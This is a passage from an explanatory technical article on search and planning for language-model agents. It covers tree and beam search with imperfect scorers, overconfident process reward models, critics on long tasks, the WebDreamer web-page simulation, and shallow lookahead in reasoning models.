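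Even the improved scorers did not make tree search worthwhile. With the best scorer for database queries, a version of CodeLlama-13B trained for the task, re-ranking solved 70.3% of the Spider questions and tree search solved 67.5%. On Bird, re-ranking solved 23.7% and tree search 21.7%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. With a perfect scorer, it would have reached 76.2% on Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking.

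Tree search failed on 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly. In 17 of them, the scorer rated a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program. When a wrong partial program scored highly, the search committed to it and hardly explored anything else. The scoring rule probably made this worse, because the search completed each partial program several times and kept only the highest score, which favours steps that the scorer overrates.

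The 90% threshold is a rough guide at best. The simulated scorer made mistakes at random, but a real one tends to repeat a mistake on similar programs, and more search can't correct that. The threshold also comes from only one, fairly weak generator. GPT-4 Turbo was already above 90% on GSM8K in 2024, but the researchers left it out of the full planning tests because of its cost.

### Why a larger search can fall behind

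Search with an imperfect scorer can also do worse than using no scorer. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many independent solutions. They used two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct.

They tested both an outcome value model, which estimated the chance of eventual success, and a process reward model, which judged whether the steps were correct. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH, a set of competition problems.

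| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In every comparison, search led with one solution but trailed with 32. With the outcome value model, search lost its lead on MATH at four solutions. On GSM8K, which is easier, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 points with one solution and trailed by about 5 points with 32.

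The comparison favoured search in one respect, because beam search wrote about eight candidates for every step it kept and so produced roughly eight times as much text per finished solution. But coverage favours repeated sampling, because it gives full credit if any of the 32 solutions is correct, even if nobody has identified which one. That is fair if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, although a user who wants one answer still needs a way to choose it.

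When beam search with the outcome value model failed, the scorer was usually the cause. In 77% to 89% of failures, the language model had written at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the search dropped every such solution at some step. The researchers counted a partial solution as able to succeed if at least one of the model's 4 or 16 completions of it was correct.

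Generating more candidates did not solve this. Yu and colleagues examined the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had a usable first step among the candidates. But the chance that the scorer kept a usable one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell, since a larger set also contains more wrong steps that the scorer overrates.

They then made the selection partly random. Each candidate's chance of being picked was proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0, so the choice is almost random. Yet the share of selections that kept a usable candidate rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, by 6.1 on MATH and by 11.2 on the two sets with difficulty levels missing from training.

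Picking candidates almost at random can work better than taking the highest-scoring ones, because the random picks are more varied. If six of 64 candidates are usable, eight random picks include at least one of them 57% of the time. The eight highest-scoring candidates may all be near-copies of the same mistake.

Another remedy was to have the model randomly complete each partial solution once and to apply the same scorer to the finished version. This raised the success rate of the selections by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the scorer is less accurate on partial solutions than on finished ones. The researchers tested both remedies only on individual selections, not on whole searches.

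### Overconfident scores

Park and colleagues measured how far the scores are from the real chances of success. They had six language models write solutions to problems from a MATH test set and from AIME, a harder American competition. They then had the model that wrote each partial solution complete it many times, and compared the success rate with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open process reward models of the time.

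The scores were mostly too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. The researchers measured the error by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its success rate. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, before and after they retrained the scorer.

| Model that writes the solution | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
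| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

A scorer can have a small gap without being able to distinguish good partial solutions from bad ones. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so a scorer that always returned 0 would have a gap close to zero.

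The retrained scorer predicts a range instead of a single number. For the lower end of the range, training penalizes overestimation nine times as heavily as underestimation of the same size, so the average penalty is lowest when the true chance exceeds the estimate about 90% of the time.

Such a cautious estimate is useful for deciding how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one correct solution with probability C takes about

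$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For C = 99%, that is 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 44 if p is 0.1. A program that believes in 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 stops after two attempts, and both fail 81% of the time.

With 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.2-1B got 47.6% of the MATH problems right. When the original scores set the number of attempts, their overconfidence led the program to make only about one per problem, and accuracy fell to 22.8%. With the retrained scorer, the program made 64% of the full number of attempts and got 46.2% right. On AIME, it made more than 90% of the full number, so it saved few attempts.

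Retraining the scores in this way doesn't necessarily improve a search. If a correction lowers all scores but preserves their order, beam search will keep the same plans. Park and colleagues' correction can change the order because it accounts for the problem and the step's position, but in their experiments with complete solutions, they still ranked the solutions by the original scores.

Later papers refine the estimate of uncertainty. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) predicts the whole distribution because separately predicted limits can cross, putting the 10% limit above the 50% limit. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains the scorer to estimate how reliable each score is.

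### Scores far from the end

An agent that shops online or repairs software may take a hundred steps, whereas a mathematical solution may take ten. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a value network, called a critic, can predict an agent's final reward when the end of the task is many steps away. The critic was trained on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

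Researchers took many unfinished tasks and had the agent try several different next actions in each. To estimate each action's value, they had the agent continue the task from that point several times. They then checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as these estimates did. The critic's predictions were less accurate the further a task was from its end. In the third of cases furthest from the end, its ranking was close to chance.

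The test may exaggerate the decline. Early in a task, one action seldom decides the outcome, so the actions' true values are close together, and estimates from a few continuations can't rank them reliably. Even a perfect critic would often disagree with those estimates. However, the critic's predictions of the reward itself also became less accurate, a measure that doesn't depend on ranking similar actions.

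Liu and colleagues added a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed, and weighted it by its measured accuracy. Suppose 40% of tasks succeed. Always predicting 40% gives an average squared error of 0.24. If the new output has an error of 0.18, that is 25% lower. The weight is the product of two such measures, so if both were 25%, it would be about 6%. Agents trained with this method succeeded up to 4.1 percentage points more often than agents trained with the comparison methods. The three base models included Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small by 2026 standards.

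Scores can also become less accurate as a task goes on. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) had Nemotron 3 Ultra attempt 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and scored each unfinished attempt every ten steps, up to step 100. The scores rose with length whether or not the attempt was going well, which made them less accurate in long attempts. The paper concludes that its scorer can compare attempts of equal length, but not different points in the same attempt.

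A scorer that gives longer plans a bonus causes more trouble for tree search than for beam search. Beam search compares plans with the same number of steps, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking. Tree search may compare a 20-step plan with a 60-step plan and rank the second higher only because it is longer. Chess engines have a similar problem when they compare evaluations from different search depths.

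An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a score. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that research a question over many steps and found that their confidence at intermediate steps is a weak predictor of failure. These agents often abandon one line of enquiry and start another. An agent may have low confidence in a line it is about to drop and then succeed with the next, or it may be confident in a line that fails.

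### Simulated web pages

An agent on a live website can't explore freely, because it can't take back an order or a deleted message. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, had a language model imagine the result of each click instead. Their program, WebDreamer, works like this:

1. GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant.
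2. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change.
3. It rates the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
4. The program carries out the best action, looks at the real page and starts again.

The paper's later version compares WebDreamer with a simpler agent that picks each action without simulating anything. On 100 real-website tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, WebDreamer completed 37 and the simpler agent completed 26. The difference of 11 has a margin of error of about 13 because there were so few tasks. WebDreamer also did better on two other benchmarks. It completed 23.6% of 233 tasks on copies of websites, compared with 17.6% for the simpler agent, and 25.0% of 104 tasks on real websites, compared with 20.2%.

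The copied websites also allowed the researchers to test a tree search that really clicks through the pages. To go back, it resets the site and repeats its earlier clicks. It completed 26.2% of the tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but took four to five times as long.

The simulation itself contributed to the gain. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly, without simulating their results, the agent improved only slightly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such results. A search can do arbitrarily badly if it scores each step only by how good that step looks by itself. For example, if ten dead ends score 0.9 and the only good first step scores 0.5, a beam search that keeps ten plans drops the good one immediately. Keeping more plans doesn't help if there are enough dead ends to fill the larger beam, but looking one step ahead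 may reveal them. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect estimate of eventual success, which would already account for the dead ends.

WebDreamer did best when it simulated a single action. When it simulated two or three in a row, it still beat the simple agent, but by less. After imagining the first page, GPT-4o tended to propose whatever action the task called for next, even if the imagined page had no button for it. All the simulated plans then seemed to make progress, so their scores no longer helped WebDreamer choose between them.

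GPT-4o fills gaps in its simulation with events that suit the plan, so the imagined outcome improves as the prediction becomes less accurate. In a robot's model, by contrast, small errors grow gradually. Restarting the simulation from each real page removes the invented details, but it can't undo a bad purchase the agent has already made.

A much smaller model could do nearly as well. Gu and colleagues recorded 3.1 million actions on real web pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe their effects. With this model as the simulator, WebDreamer completed 35% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 31% when it used the same model before this training. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that the main difficulty in this kind of search is now evaluating each branch efficiently and accurately, rather than deciding how to search.

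### Reasoning models that look ahead in their own text

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, often considering several courses of action, so they can search without a separate program or scorer. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how these models search in a simple game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board.

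In a tournament, 27 models played 1,404 games. For 14 models with fully visible reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 converted each reasoning text into a tree of the moves it mentioned. The deepest line in a text averaged 1.78 plies, with model averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study had estimated 4 to 6 plies for human players. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead brought no additional benefit.

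The researchers then tried to predict the models' moves with two simple formulas. One applied minimax to the whole tree, and the other evaluated only the position after each first move. The second predicted every model's moves better. It alone predicted the move correctly in 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns for the minimax formula alone.

Both formulas evaluated positions with the same weighted count of patterns, such as three pieces in a row, so they could miss other ways a model might use its deeper lines. The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and let the models choose again. This test also indicated that the choice depended mainly on the shallow moves. So in this game the models wrote down later moves but gave them little weight.

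*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for plans inside the networks rather than in their text, and found that the exact final answer becomes predictable only about one step before the reasoning ends. This is expected in some tasks. For example, if a model counts digits to find whether a total is odd or even, the last digit can still reverse the answer.

Newer models do not clearly avoid the failures seen in 2024. Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores still rose with length in September 2026, and the board-game study found shallow planning in models trained to reason. However, the study could not analyse GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which also played in the tournament, because their providers release only summaries of their reasoning. The strongest commercial models may plan differently.

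### Backtracking and fresh rollouts

A search that never returns to an earlier step can't recover once it has dropped the right plan. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies this problem in language models that write text step by step and use a scorer to choose each step. Small scoring errors can multiply across steps. If the scorer inflates the odds of a path by 10% at each of 20 steps, those odds end up about 6.7 times too high (1.1²⁰).

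The paper's method sometimes erases the most recent text and continues from an earlier point, following rules from the theory of random processes. The paper proves that this keeps the errors from multiplying if the scorer's errors meet certain conditions. Backtracking works for a proof or a program because deleting text does no harm, but an agent on a live website usually can't backtrack.

Another correction is to replace the learned estimate with new rollouts. *ProAct* (2026) argues that language-model agents act too slowly to collect the millions of steps that a reliable critic needs, so the critic's values fluctuate widely. It instead estimates values from fast simulated continuations. For a task that succeeds half the time, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, regardless of how many steps remain. But if a simple, fast policy plays the rollouts, they may give a value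 near zero to a plan that only the language model could complete.
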